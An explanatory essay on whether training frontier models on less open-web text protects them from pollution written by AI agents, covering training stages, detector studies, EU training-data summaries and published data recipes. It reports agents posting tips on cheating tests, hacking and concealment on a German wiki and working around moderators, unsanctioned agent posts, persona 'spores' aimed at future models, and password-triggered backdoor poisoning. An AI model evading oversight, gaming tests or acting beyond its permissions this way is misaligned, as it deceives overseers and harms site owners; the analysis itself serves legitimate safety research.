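# Whether training on less open-web text protects future AI models from a polluted web

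## How could text written by AI agents reach a future model?

Web pollution is text that autonomous AI agents leave on the open web and that would harm a language model trained on it, whether or not anyone intended the harm. An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Such agents can open accounts, edit wikis and post on forums. The companies that build language models use automated programs to collect training text from the same public pages. The blog post *I'm worried about adversarial training data* describes this loop, in which language models both write to the internet and read from it.

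One answer to the worry about a polluted web is that the newest models depend on the web less than earlier models did, so the pollution should matter less. To test this, we need to know where text enters a model.

### How developers train a frontier model

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model works through trillions of tokens of text (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and predicts each one from those before it. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its training data policy that a model learns language patterns and basic facts about the world at this stage, and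 that it does not store text the way a database does. Deleting a bad page from the dataset therefore doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and the model has no matching entry to delete.

The next stage is mid-training, which is smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and provisionally defines it as any phase between the two, usually with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and instructions, mixed with some of the general text from pretraining. Developers use the stage to strengthen chosen abilities (mathematics, coding, reasoning, handling long documents) without losing the general ones, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

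*ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and agentic search, describes a mid-training schedule of about 600 billion tokens, drawn from a pool of 2.86 trillion. The schedule had three steps, each with longer documents than the last. Over those steps, material showing agents at work rose from 1.5% to 3.3% of the mix, and repeated pretraining data fell from 13% to 9%. Web text kept a fairly steady share throughout. Crawled text, which automated programs collect from public pages, can therefore enter a model during both pretraining and mid-training.

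Post-training turns the pretrained model, a very good autocomplete, into an assistant or an agent. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score. In the version Anthropic describes, the model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers rate them. Other tasks can be scored without reviewers. *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn* (2025), by Pierre-Carl Langlais of the Paris startup Pleias, describes mathematics tasks with formal checks on the answer, and coding tasks in which the model's program runs inside a sealed container and the outcome becomes training material.

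Anthropic's policy lists four sources of training data: public web pages collected by its crawler, ClaudeBot; datasets that it buys, finds openly available or obtains by agreement; user data, such as feedback and conversations whose owners have opted in; and data it generates internally. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The official template for the summary has similar headings. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide from a compliance vendor, lists private datasets, crawled data, user data, synthetic data and a remainder that includes digitised offline material. Synthetic text is training text that a model writes for the developer. The published summaries can give little detail. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026)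 describes its non-public datasets from third parties only as "covering diverse domains and content types".

Broadly, crawled text goes into pretraining and, to a lesser extent, mid-training. Licensed collections go into the same two stages, user data and RL tasks are used mostly in post-training, and synthetic text is used at every stage. Anthropic notes that it may use the same material at more than one stage and in newer versions of its models. A page crawled this year could therefore end up in a model several generations from now, even if the site's owner has since taken it down.

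In the simplest route, an agent posts on a public page, a crawler downloads the page, and the developer's cleaning programs either discard the text or let it through to pretraining. (Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and sorting text with classifiers in the system card for Claude Fable 5, the document that accompanied the model's release.) For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected the posts of Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents do nearly all the writing, without needing to log in. Links in the posts led most often to Moltbook itself, with 13,352 occurrences. Crawlers find new pages by following links, and the researchers list the contamination of future crawls through these self-links among the remaining risks.

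### What polluted text could do

Poisoning is deliberate pollution, in which a person or an AI system writes text to change the behaviour of models trained on it. Text written for other purposes can also be pollution. For example, an agent might post advice on cheating in a test for other agents to find, and that advice is pollution if a later model learns to cheat from it. There are four kinds of possible damage, and they differ enough that evidence about one is of little use in judging another.

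One possible harm is a hidden behaviour that activates only when the model sees a particular trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes a model that behaves normally until a password appears in a prompt, then drops its safety training and follows whatever instructions come next. Someone testing the model without knowing the password may see nothing wrong. This harm looks hard to cause by accident, because somebody has to pair the trigger with the behaviour.

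Polluted text can also give a model a false or slanted belief. The standard example comes from human propagandists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes the Pravda network, whose operators publish large volumes of pro-Russian material and wait for automated collectors to pick it up, a tactic called "LLM grooming". A model trained on enough of this material may repeat its claims to a user who asks an innocent question about the war in Ukraine.

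A less obvious harm is that agent-written text could change a future model's picture of how AI systems behave. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model has to fill out that role, partly from what it has read about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests this with synthetic documents in which an AI faces a dilemma and takes either the aligned action (the one its developers would want) or the misaligned one. In one dilemma, the AI has found a way to alter its own training data to become more autonomous and less responsive to its operators. The paper concludes that even the amount of discussion about AI that occurs naturally in training text affects how aligned a model turns out. Many pages of agents swapping tips on how to evade human monitors would add unusually vivid examples to that discussion.

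Finally, text written by AI agents could cause a general loss of quality. The Bulletin's article cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* on "model collapse", the deterioration that occurs when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. In a smaller and more concrete test, Brach and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on Moltbook posts and gave it TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Its score fell from 36.6% to 18.7% in the strongest of three training settings. When they trained the same model on an equal quantity of Reddit posts, the score fell to 21.4%, and in the weakest setting Reddit did slightly more damage than Moltbook. So most of the decline seems to come from training an assistant on forum chatter of any kind, and little of it from agents having written the posts. Fine-tuning only on forum posts also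 differs from pretraining, where the same posts would be a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens.

### Why rogue agents are a distinct source

Spammers, propagandists and careless publishers filled the web with bad text long before AI agents could write there. Rogue agents, meaning autonomous agents that operate outside the control of their developer or owner, are another source. The term is disputed. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University argues that the agents in this year's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside badly secured test environments. He may well be right about the cause, but an agent that nobody meant to let onto a public website is still outside the control of its developer or owner.

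The best documented case is DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) draws on a report by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. Over roughly two months, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki and used it as a message board for tips on cheating, hacking and concealment. The agents remained active after moderators began deleting pages in June, and one posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

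Agents probably posted on sites other than DseWiki. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, nobody has independently confirmed much of the material, and OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki.

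AI agents wrote 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments in twelve days on Moltbook, a forum that welcomes them, and some accounts posted up to about 5,000 times. The agents' owners had put them there, and activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were prompting much of it. Still, the same software could write as fast on sites that had not invited agents.

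How long a rogue agent could go on writing depends partly on how easily people can shut it down. The DseWiki activity stopped abruptly, and the Nightingale researchers infer that OpenAI employees found the agents and shut them down. An agent running on hardware that its developer does not control would be harder to stop. In the Gulf News article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, describes how an AI system might rent computing power from a cloud provider, after which "there's no one to turn you off". No AI system is publicly known to have done this. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes full escape, which he calls hypothetical but perhaps close, from breaking into other people's computers or out of confinement, both of which AI systems have already done.

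Unlike a spammer seeking clicks, an AI system might have a stake in what later models are like. Forethought lists a misaligned AI system among the possible authors of a poisoning attack, alongside foreign powers and company insiders. One of its examples of a hidden goal is to advance a certain person's interests and pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AIs. Forethought thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and its note focuses on tampering inside a company, with little if any attention to the public web. The agents' reported posts on DseWiki were about the tests they were facing and how to avoid being caught. Agents have therefore written text on public pages, but it remains a hypothesis that they would do so to shape later models. Three of the four harms do not require that motive.

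### The reassuring argument

The idea that web pretraining will end is older than the worry about agents. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, accepted an award at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) reports that he declared there that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but the stock of text does not, "because we have but one internet". He suggested that models could generate new data themselves, or could weigh several answers before settling on one. The reported argument did not mention pollution.

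Others have since described the change as under way. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. Langlais describes a "synthetic turn" in which frontier laboratories supplement their large pretraining datasets with synthetic material and may even be replacing them. He connects this to poisoning because he thinks web archives are impossible to filter for poisoned content at scale. SYNTH, a dataset from his company Pleias, consists of about 100 billion tokens that models generated almost entirely from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Langlais comes closest to stating the case for reassurance outright, but he has a commercial interest in it, since Pleias sells models and promotes this way of building them.

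Spelled out, that case needs three premises:

1. Frontier training relies less on the open web than it used to.
2. The sources that replace the web do not carry the web's content with them.
3. Less polluted text means proportionately less effect on the model.

A little arithmetic shows why it needs all three. Let $w$ be the fraction of training text that comes from crawling, $p$ the polluted fraction of that crawled text, and $q$ the polluted fraction of everything else. The polluted share of all training text is then

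$$s = wp + (1-w)q.$$

Suppose that one token in a thousand of crawled text is polluted, and that a developer cuts crawled text from 80% of the mix to 40%. If the replacement text is clean ($q = 0$), the polluted share falls by half, from 0.08% to 0.04%. If the replacement text is as polluted as the web, perhaps because a model produced it by rewording web pages, the share is 0.1% before the change and 0.1% after it. (RL fits the formula only loosely, because there the model writes much of what it learns from.)

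The premise of proportional effect is that harm grows in step with the share $s$, so halving $s$ halves the harm. But the harm might depend instead on the absolute number of polluted documents or tokens in the training data, which stays the same if a developer halves $s$ while doubling the size of the training set. The posts in the Moltbook dataset come to about 23 million tokens. In a corpus of two trillion tokens, the size of the open collection that Pleias publishes, they would make up roughly one part in 86,000, but the model would still be trained on all 23 million.

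## How much of the web do machines and agents write?

Nobody knows the polluted fraction of crawled text, the $p$ in the formula above. Researchers have instead measured the fraction of web pages that a language model wrote or helped to write, which is larger than $p$ and easier to measure. They run pages from a web archive through a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a model was involved. Some detectors, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. Others, such as Binoculars, score how predictable the text is to a pair of language models.

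### New pages and whole crawls

Estimates of the share of newly published web pages that AI writes or helps write range from about a third to three quarters. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had generated or assisted with roughly 35% of new pages by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and classes 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-generated. The highest estimate comes from *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025), a study for the search-marketing company Ahrefs that counts every page with any AI text.

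Other researchers have sampled everything a crawler finds, old and new, usually from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 24% of pages in all languages a month later. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites by whether their prose is mostly machine-written.

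| Study | Sample | Detector and error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived by the Wayback Machine, August 2022 to May 2025; longest paragraph only | Pangram v3; no errors above 50 words in the researchers' own small tests | About 35% AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates from 2020 to March 2026 | Average of three detectors; false alarms 1.4–1.8%, average misses 0.1–2.0% | 49.9% mainly AI-generated in early 2026 |
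| Law | 900,000 English pages new to Ahrefs' crawler in April 2025, one per domain | Ahrefs' own detector; no error rate given | 74.2% contain some AI text; 2.5% are entirely AI |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram; flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT | 10% in July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, 2019 to August 2026; at least 500 characters each | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English; estimate corrected for both kinds of error | About 24% in August 2026; 32.8% of English-only pages |
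| He and Govindan | 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, at least 15 English prose pages each | Binoculars, pooled over each site's pages; false alarms 0.12%, misses about 2% on older models' text | 20.9% of sites first archived in early 2026 |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. Law's sample yields 74% if one counts pages with any AI text, but 2.5% if one counts only pages written entirely by AI. Graphite looked only at articles, which companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic, so one would expect a higher share there.

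The larger difference is between new pages and a crawl, which also picks up pages written before ChatGPT existed. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of all pages in one snapshot, but on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. If the dated pages were typical, those figures would imply that only about 29% of the snapshot was written after ChatGPT's release (0.10 divided by 0.35). They may well not be typical, since the Pew Research Center found a date on only 10–15% of pages. Still, reading "half of new articles" as "half of what a crawler collects" overstates the share several times over. The share would be lower still in a training set that pools many years of crawls, before any filtering.

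AI's share of a whole crawl can also keep rising after its share of new pages levels off, because the new pages contain more AI text than the older ones they join. Graphite finds that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that its share of the whole crawl has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the previous two years. If AI's share of all new pages were steady, its share of the crawl would rise more and more slowly. The acceleration therefore suggests that AI's share of other kinds of page is rising towards its share of articles.

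A harder discrepancy to explain is the one between 10% and 32.8%, both for English pages, from the same archive, a month apart and with the same main detector. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages flagged, without correcting for the detector's mistakes. The standard correction is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{f - a}{b - a},$$

where $f$ is the flagged share, $a$ is the rate of false alarms and $b$ is the fraction of machine text that the detector catches. Visokay and colleagues measured $b$ at about 0.725 for fully machine-written English. With $f = 0.10$ and $a = 0.01$, the corrected share is only about 12.6%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, which are some 42% of what Common Crawl captures. If all the machine text were on the longer pages, the share there would be about 22%, still well short of 32.8%. The rest may come from how each team extracted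 the text and where it set the detector's threshold.

The higher figure calls for some caution. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars as a second, independent check on English pages, but in their fitted model it performs close to chance on real web text, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram and the corrections to it. Both figures could also be too low, because they may miss text from the newest models. When He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with a commercial site builder in September 2026, their Binoculars-based method caught none of them, though Pangram's paid detector caught them all. The evidence doesn't allow an estimate much more precise than a tenth to a third of English pages.

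Machine text is also spread unevenly. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many well-linked sites link to them, and found machine text on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group and 27.5% in the lowest-ranked. The share was about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. A developer who prefers well-known sources would therefore collect less machine text, but a domain that was once reputable may now host it. CGS.org, formerly the site of the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, now carries generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos, and He and Govindan class it as mostly machine-written.

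Most of this text isn't pollution in the sense used here. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their monthly samples and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false claims. They also found that AI-written pages resembled each other in meaning more than other pages did, with an average similarity score 33% higher. That similarity is relevant to a general loss of quality in later models, but it has little to do with hidden triggers or advice about evading monitors.

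### Who decided to publish?

A detector uses only a page's wording, which gives little clue to how the page came to be online. A plumber who pastes a chatbot's paragraph about boilers onto his website counts the same as a company whose software publishes thousands of articles a week. An agent that opened an account and posted something unprompted would also count the same.

People who ask AI for text probably account for much of what machines write on the web. In a survey that Law describes, 87% of 879 content marketers said they used AI to create or help create content. Automated publishing is easy to find too. He and Govindan traced 18 sites to a single advertising account. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites hold more than 290,000 posts. Another 32 near-identical sites carry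 no advertising. They link to sites in a Russian network whose customers pay for links to improve their search rankings. In both groups, a person chose the purpose and started the automated publishing, even if nobody read the articles.

None of the six studies measures the text that matters most here, which is text that an autonomous agent published on its own initiative. No one else appears to have measured it for the web as a whole. The studies are also poorly suited to detecting it, because agents have so far appeared mostly on forums and message boards. Visokay and colleagues exclude individual posts and comments because detectors are unreliable on short text, and Common Crawl can't reach pages behind a login.

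The known cases of agents writing on the web are tiny by comparison. A typical Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages long enough to test, so a 24% share means roughly 380 million machine-written pages. OpenAI's agents made a little over 15,000 edits to DseWiki. The 232,000 posts collected from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, are fewer than those on the 18 sites about eggs and similar topics. Even if agents had written ten times as much as in these two cases combined, the 24% would change by less than the estimate's margin of error. The machine-written share of the web therefore gives almost no information about $p$.

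### Agents that publish

DseWiki remains the best-verified case of agents publishing without permission. Moltbook is far larger, but it is unclear how much of its writing was the agents' own idea. The forum opened in January 2026, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days and could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents rather than people or simple bots. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days. That volume is good evidence of automation but poor evidence that an agent chose to post, because a spam program could do the same.

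*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) goes furthest in trying to separate the agents from their owners. It measures how regularly each account posts, using the variation in the gaps between posts relative to the average gap. Agents that run on a schedule should post at even intervals, and a person who steps in should make the intervals less even. The irregular accounts, which the paper treats as human-influenced, concentrated on promotion and spam, while the regular accounts spread their posts more evenly over technical, philosophical and social subjects. This is a sensible test for day-to-day intervention, but it can't detect instructions that an owner wrote at the start.

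Those instructions can be very broad. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave agents on Moltbook different sets of operating rules. One set, labelled "Maverick", includes the line "Post freely whenever you have something to contribute" and tells the agent not to wait for human input. An agent with those rules chooses its own subjects and words, and no person approves its posts, but it is also following its configuration, so acting "on its own initiative" is a matter of degree. The last step, when text that no person chose or checked goes onto a public page, is probably what matters for training a later model.

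Other cases are smaller and leave similar doubts. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Readers could not tell from the post how far the agent's operator had shaped or encouraged it. Some articles carry the byline of a self-declared autonomous agent, but a person could write such a byline as easily as a machine. Agents also made unsanctioned posts in tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Because testers know what they asked an agent to do, such tests are better evidence than a byline that agents act on their own initiative, but they can't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

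What agents write may matter more than how much they write. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites an analysis by Manik in which 18.4% of Moltbook posts contained language that prompts the reader to act. Instructions from one agent to others are rare in ordinary web text, and they are closer to the worrying kinds of pollution than another article on an everyday topic is.

### Text written for future models

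Most of the agents' known posts were written for people or other agents to read at the time. Two well-known reports describe text aimed at future models. One concerns the Pravda network's pro-Russian articles. In the other, from 2025, Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that ask their users to post "spores", pieces of text meant to carry the persona into later models. A model writes the text and a person who has grown attached to the persona posts it, so the agent doesn't need its own account, and a site that blocks bots would let the post through.

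Both are evidence of an attempt to influence training, but it is much less clear whether either has succeeded. A chatbot repeating a Pravda story is weak evidence that its training was affected, because many chatbots search the web while answering and can repeat an article that wasn't in their training data. That would be a fault in how the chatbot chooses sources, which the developer could fix by blocking the sites, without retraining the model. To show an effect of training, a researcher would at least have to switch search off and compare models trained with and without the articles.

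It is also unclear whether the spores reflect a stable aim. A chatbot that writes about preserving itself in future models may just be continuing a dramatic story that it built with the user. The text could still affect a later model if enough copies reached its training data. But similar personas in later models would not prove that this had happened, because those models also learn from the same science fiction and mystical writing as the earlier ones, and users can paste an old persona's text into a new chat. Outsiders can't check the training data for the posts, because developers of frontier models publish only broad summaries of what they used.

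## How much crawled text do frontier models still train on?

The argument that training on less open-web text will protect future models assumes that frontier developers rely on the open web less than they used to. Every developer knows how much crawled text it uses, but few publish the figures. For the most capable models, the main public evidence is the summary of training content that European law requires. A smaller group of developers provides exact figures by releasing their data recipes.

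### What developers disclose under European law

According to the European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, the rules on public training-data summaries apply from 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, and models that were on the market before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply. On the template, a provider ticks one of three size bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider also lists large public datasets, names its crawlers and states the period when they collected pages.

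The table compares training content summaries from four companies: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The last row gives grades from *GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

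| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text size band | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Link to a list of Google's crawlers | xAI Web Crawler |
| Crawl period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | No start date; knowledge cut-off January 2025 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
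| Names Common Crawl? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses synthetic text? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grade for transparency / usefulness | C+ / D+ | C / D+ | C+ / C | C / C |

All four companies still crawl the web, and all also train on synthetic text. A "no" in the Common Crawl row means only that the company did not name the archive. xAI names no datasets in the field for large public datasets, and instead writes that the "primary source" of Grok 4.5's training is publicly available material from the internet. That description covers text, images, audio and video together, so it doesn't show how much of the text came from the web.

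The crawl periods are not directly comparable. Astra's period begins more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so other organizations' crawlers must have collected the oldest pages. The periods for Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 begin in 2024 and probably describe only the companies' own crawlers. Anthropic can get older pages from Common Crawl.

The end dates matter more here because they show which models could have trained on text by agents. Moltbook opened in January 2026, a year after Gemini 3 Pro's cut-off but within the crawl periods of the other three models. The periods for Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 also include June 2026, when OpenAI's agents were still posting on DseWiki. The overlap shows that developers were still collecting text while these sites were active, but not that either site's pages entered a training set.

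Pages from the last few weeks of a crawl were probably collected too late for most of pretraining. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 23 July 2026, the same month its crawl period ends, and pretraining a large model takes weeks or months. Either the newest pages were added at a later stage of training, or the end date reflects when ClaudeBot was running rather than what the model trained on. Both fit Anthropic's description of ClaudeBot as collecting content that "could potentially contribute" to training.

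### What the summaries leave out

The template has no field for proportions. Suppose one developer trains on 11 trillion tokens, of which 9 trillion (82%) are crawled, and a rival trains on 40 trillion, of which 4 trillion (10%) are crawled. Both would tick the same boxes in their summaries, even though the premise that frontier training relies less on the web could be true of the rival and false of the first developer.

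The size band doesn't help much either, because it has no ceiling. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* found Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 in the same band as an open model with only three billion parameters. The Commission said it wanted a minimal baseline that would protect trade secrets. Open Future, a digital-policy organisation that had proposed a stricter template, complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the official one accepts broad ranges instead of precise figures. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* also points out that the providers supply all the answers themselves and no outside body audits them.

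Two other omissions make it hard to trace a particular piece of polluted text. Companies that name Common Crawl do not state which dated snapshots they used, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A list of snapshots would show whether a model could have trained on archived pages from 2026. Under the template, companies should also list the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI lists categories such as "community and general-interest sites". An outsider who finds agents posting on a wiki therefore can't look up whether GPTBot collected that wiki.

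These gaps are one reason for the low grades in the table. The grades run from A+ to F, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* defines a transparent summary as clear, accurate and consistent. A useful one also lets the people affected understand the training process and act on what they learn. None of the four models gets more than a C for usefulness. Pleias, which publishes its training corpora, gets A+ for both transparency and usefulness for two of its models, and Thinking Machines' Inkling gets C+ for both. The lab has found a summary for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 but has not graded it yet.

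In the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the crawled-data section of the summary for Opus 5 scores 24.1% for usefulness, the lowest of eight sections, against 48.9% for the whole document. The section on private datasets scores 100%, although Anthropic describes those datasets in one vague sentence. The scores are a fair guide to whether a publisher could act on a summary, but a reader couldn't necessarily work out the mix of training data from a summary that scored well.

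NVIDIA has published both a summary and detailed technical reports for the same models, so comparing them shows how much a summary omits. In the summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, NVIDIA ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens and adds that "a substantial proportion" of the corpus is synthetic or rephrased. (Rephrased text is an existing document, usually a web page, that a model has rewritten.) The lab gives this summary a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, better than any of the four in the table. But readers need the technical report to learn that the largest model in the family trained on 20 trillion tokens, and that a little under half of them came from general web pages or rewritten versions of those pages.

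### What published recipes show

A developer first collects a pool of text and then decides how heavily to use each part. It may skip some documents and repeat others several times. If source $i$ has $n_i$ tokens in the pool and the model goes through them $r_i$ times on average, that source's share of training is

$$\frac{n_i r_i}{\sum_j n_j r_j}.$$

Web text's share of the pool can therefore be quite different from its share of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model with up to 32 billion parameters, gives an example. The institute's pool, part of a data collection called Dolma 3, holds about 9 trillion tokens, of which 8.14 trillion, or roughly 90%, are web pages from Common Crawl. After sampling, web pages supply 4.51 trillion of 5.93 trillion tokens, or 76.1%. The model trains on each web token about 0.55 times on average ($4.51/8.14$),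 while the developers enlarged the other sources, which include scientific PDFs at 13.6% of the final mix.

The developers describe this mix as natural data, so the main stage of pretraining contains no deliberately synthetic text, though it does include any machine-written pages that were in the crawl. The later mid-training mix combines the best pretraining text with exercises in mathematics, coding and question answering, but it has 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total.

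*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a model with 550 billion parameters, describes a very different mix. Pretraining had two phases. In the first 15 trillion tokens NVIDIA aimed for variety, and in the last 5 trillion for quality. Web text made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, which comes to 9.25 trillion tokens, or 46% of the total:

$$0.49 \times 15 + 0.38 \times 5 = 9.25.$$

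That 46% includes both web pages in their original wording and synthetic text. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers the next model down in size, reports that NVIDIA generates the synthetic text from filtered web documents. In the formula from the opening section, rephrased pages count as replacement text, so a developer can lower the crawled fraction $w$ just by rewriting web pages.

The 46% also leaves out crawled text that NVIDIA counts under other headings, including code and mathematics from Common Crawl and a group called Crawl++ that contains Reddit posts. The full web-derived share is therefore higher, but the headline figures don't show by how much.

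NVIDIA now rephrases much more of its crawled text. It used to rephrase only the pages that its classifiers ranked highest, but for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) it used five prompts to rephrase the next tier down, across 110 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2025. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. With five prompts, one page can enter the training data in five wordings, so the amount of synthetic text can grow much faster than the number of source pages.

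The data supplier DatologyAI rewrote even more text for a model from the company Arcee. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of 20 trillion tokens, from which Arcee sampled 17 trillion for training. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. If all the synthetic text went into the mix once, it would make up about 40% of the mix, and rephrased web text alone would make up about a third. The model would then have trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, more than all the web text in Olmo 3's mix.

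Other developers also train on NVIDIA's web text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of them from datasets that NVIDIA has released. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that also gets most of its web text from NVIDIA. Its developers repeat the highest-quality and synthetic tiers of that text several times and leave out the large medium-quality tier. If a polluted page passes NVIDIA's filters and lands in a high tier, at least three developers may train on it, one of them several times.

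| Model | Total pretraining text | Web and synthetic text | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (December 2025) | 5.93 trillion tokens | Web pages 76.1%; no deliberately synthetic text | Tokens after sampling |
| Trinity Large (February 2026) | 17 trillion tokens | About 40% synthetic, including about 33% rephrased web text | Tokens generated, as a fraction of the 20-trillion mix; assumes one use of each |
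| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 20 trillion tokens | General web pages and their rephrased versions 46%; other synthetic sets extra | Tokens after sampling |
| German-English model (July 2026) | About 23 trillion tokens in the first phase | Most web text from NVIDIA's releases, original and rephrased | Tokens after repeats; approximate |
| Motif 3 (August 2026) | About 12.5 trillion tokens | About 70% from NVIDIA's releases, crawled and synthetic | Tokens in the full corpus |

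All of these figures are in tokens. The web's share of documents would usually be larger, because a typical web page is much shorter than a scientific paper.

### The share and the amount

Judging by the recipes, the share of crawled text in its original wording has probably fallen, at least among developers that use a lot of synthetic text. Web pages make up three quarters of Olmo 3's mix, while general web pages and their rewritten versions together make up less than half of Nemotron 3 Ultra's. But the two developers have different aims, and Olmo 3 is only six months older. The comparison shows that a capable model can be trained with a smaller web share, but not that the whole industry has moved that way.

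There is better evidence of change in what NVIDIA has added lately. The new data for Ultra consists of 173 billion tokens of code from GitHub, several legal collections, and synthetic sets such as questions generated from Wikipedia articles. None of the additions is a new general web crawl. The code amounts to less than 1% of Ultra's training total, though, and web text is still the largest component by far. The web's share also falls from 49% to 38% as NVIDIA turns from variety to quality late in pretraining. That fits the idea that developers value other sources more highly, token for token, but still need the web for bulk and breadth. (In ZGCM-1's mid-training, by contrast, the web's share stayed fairly steady.)

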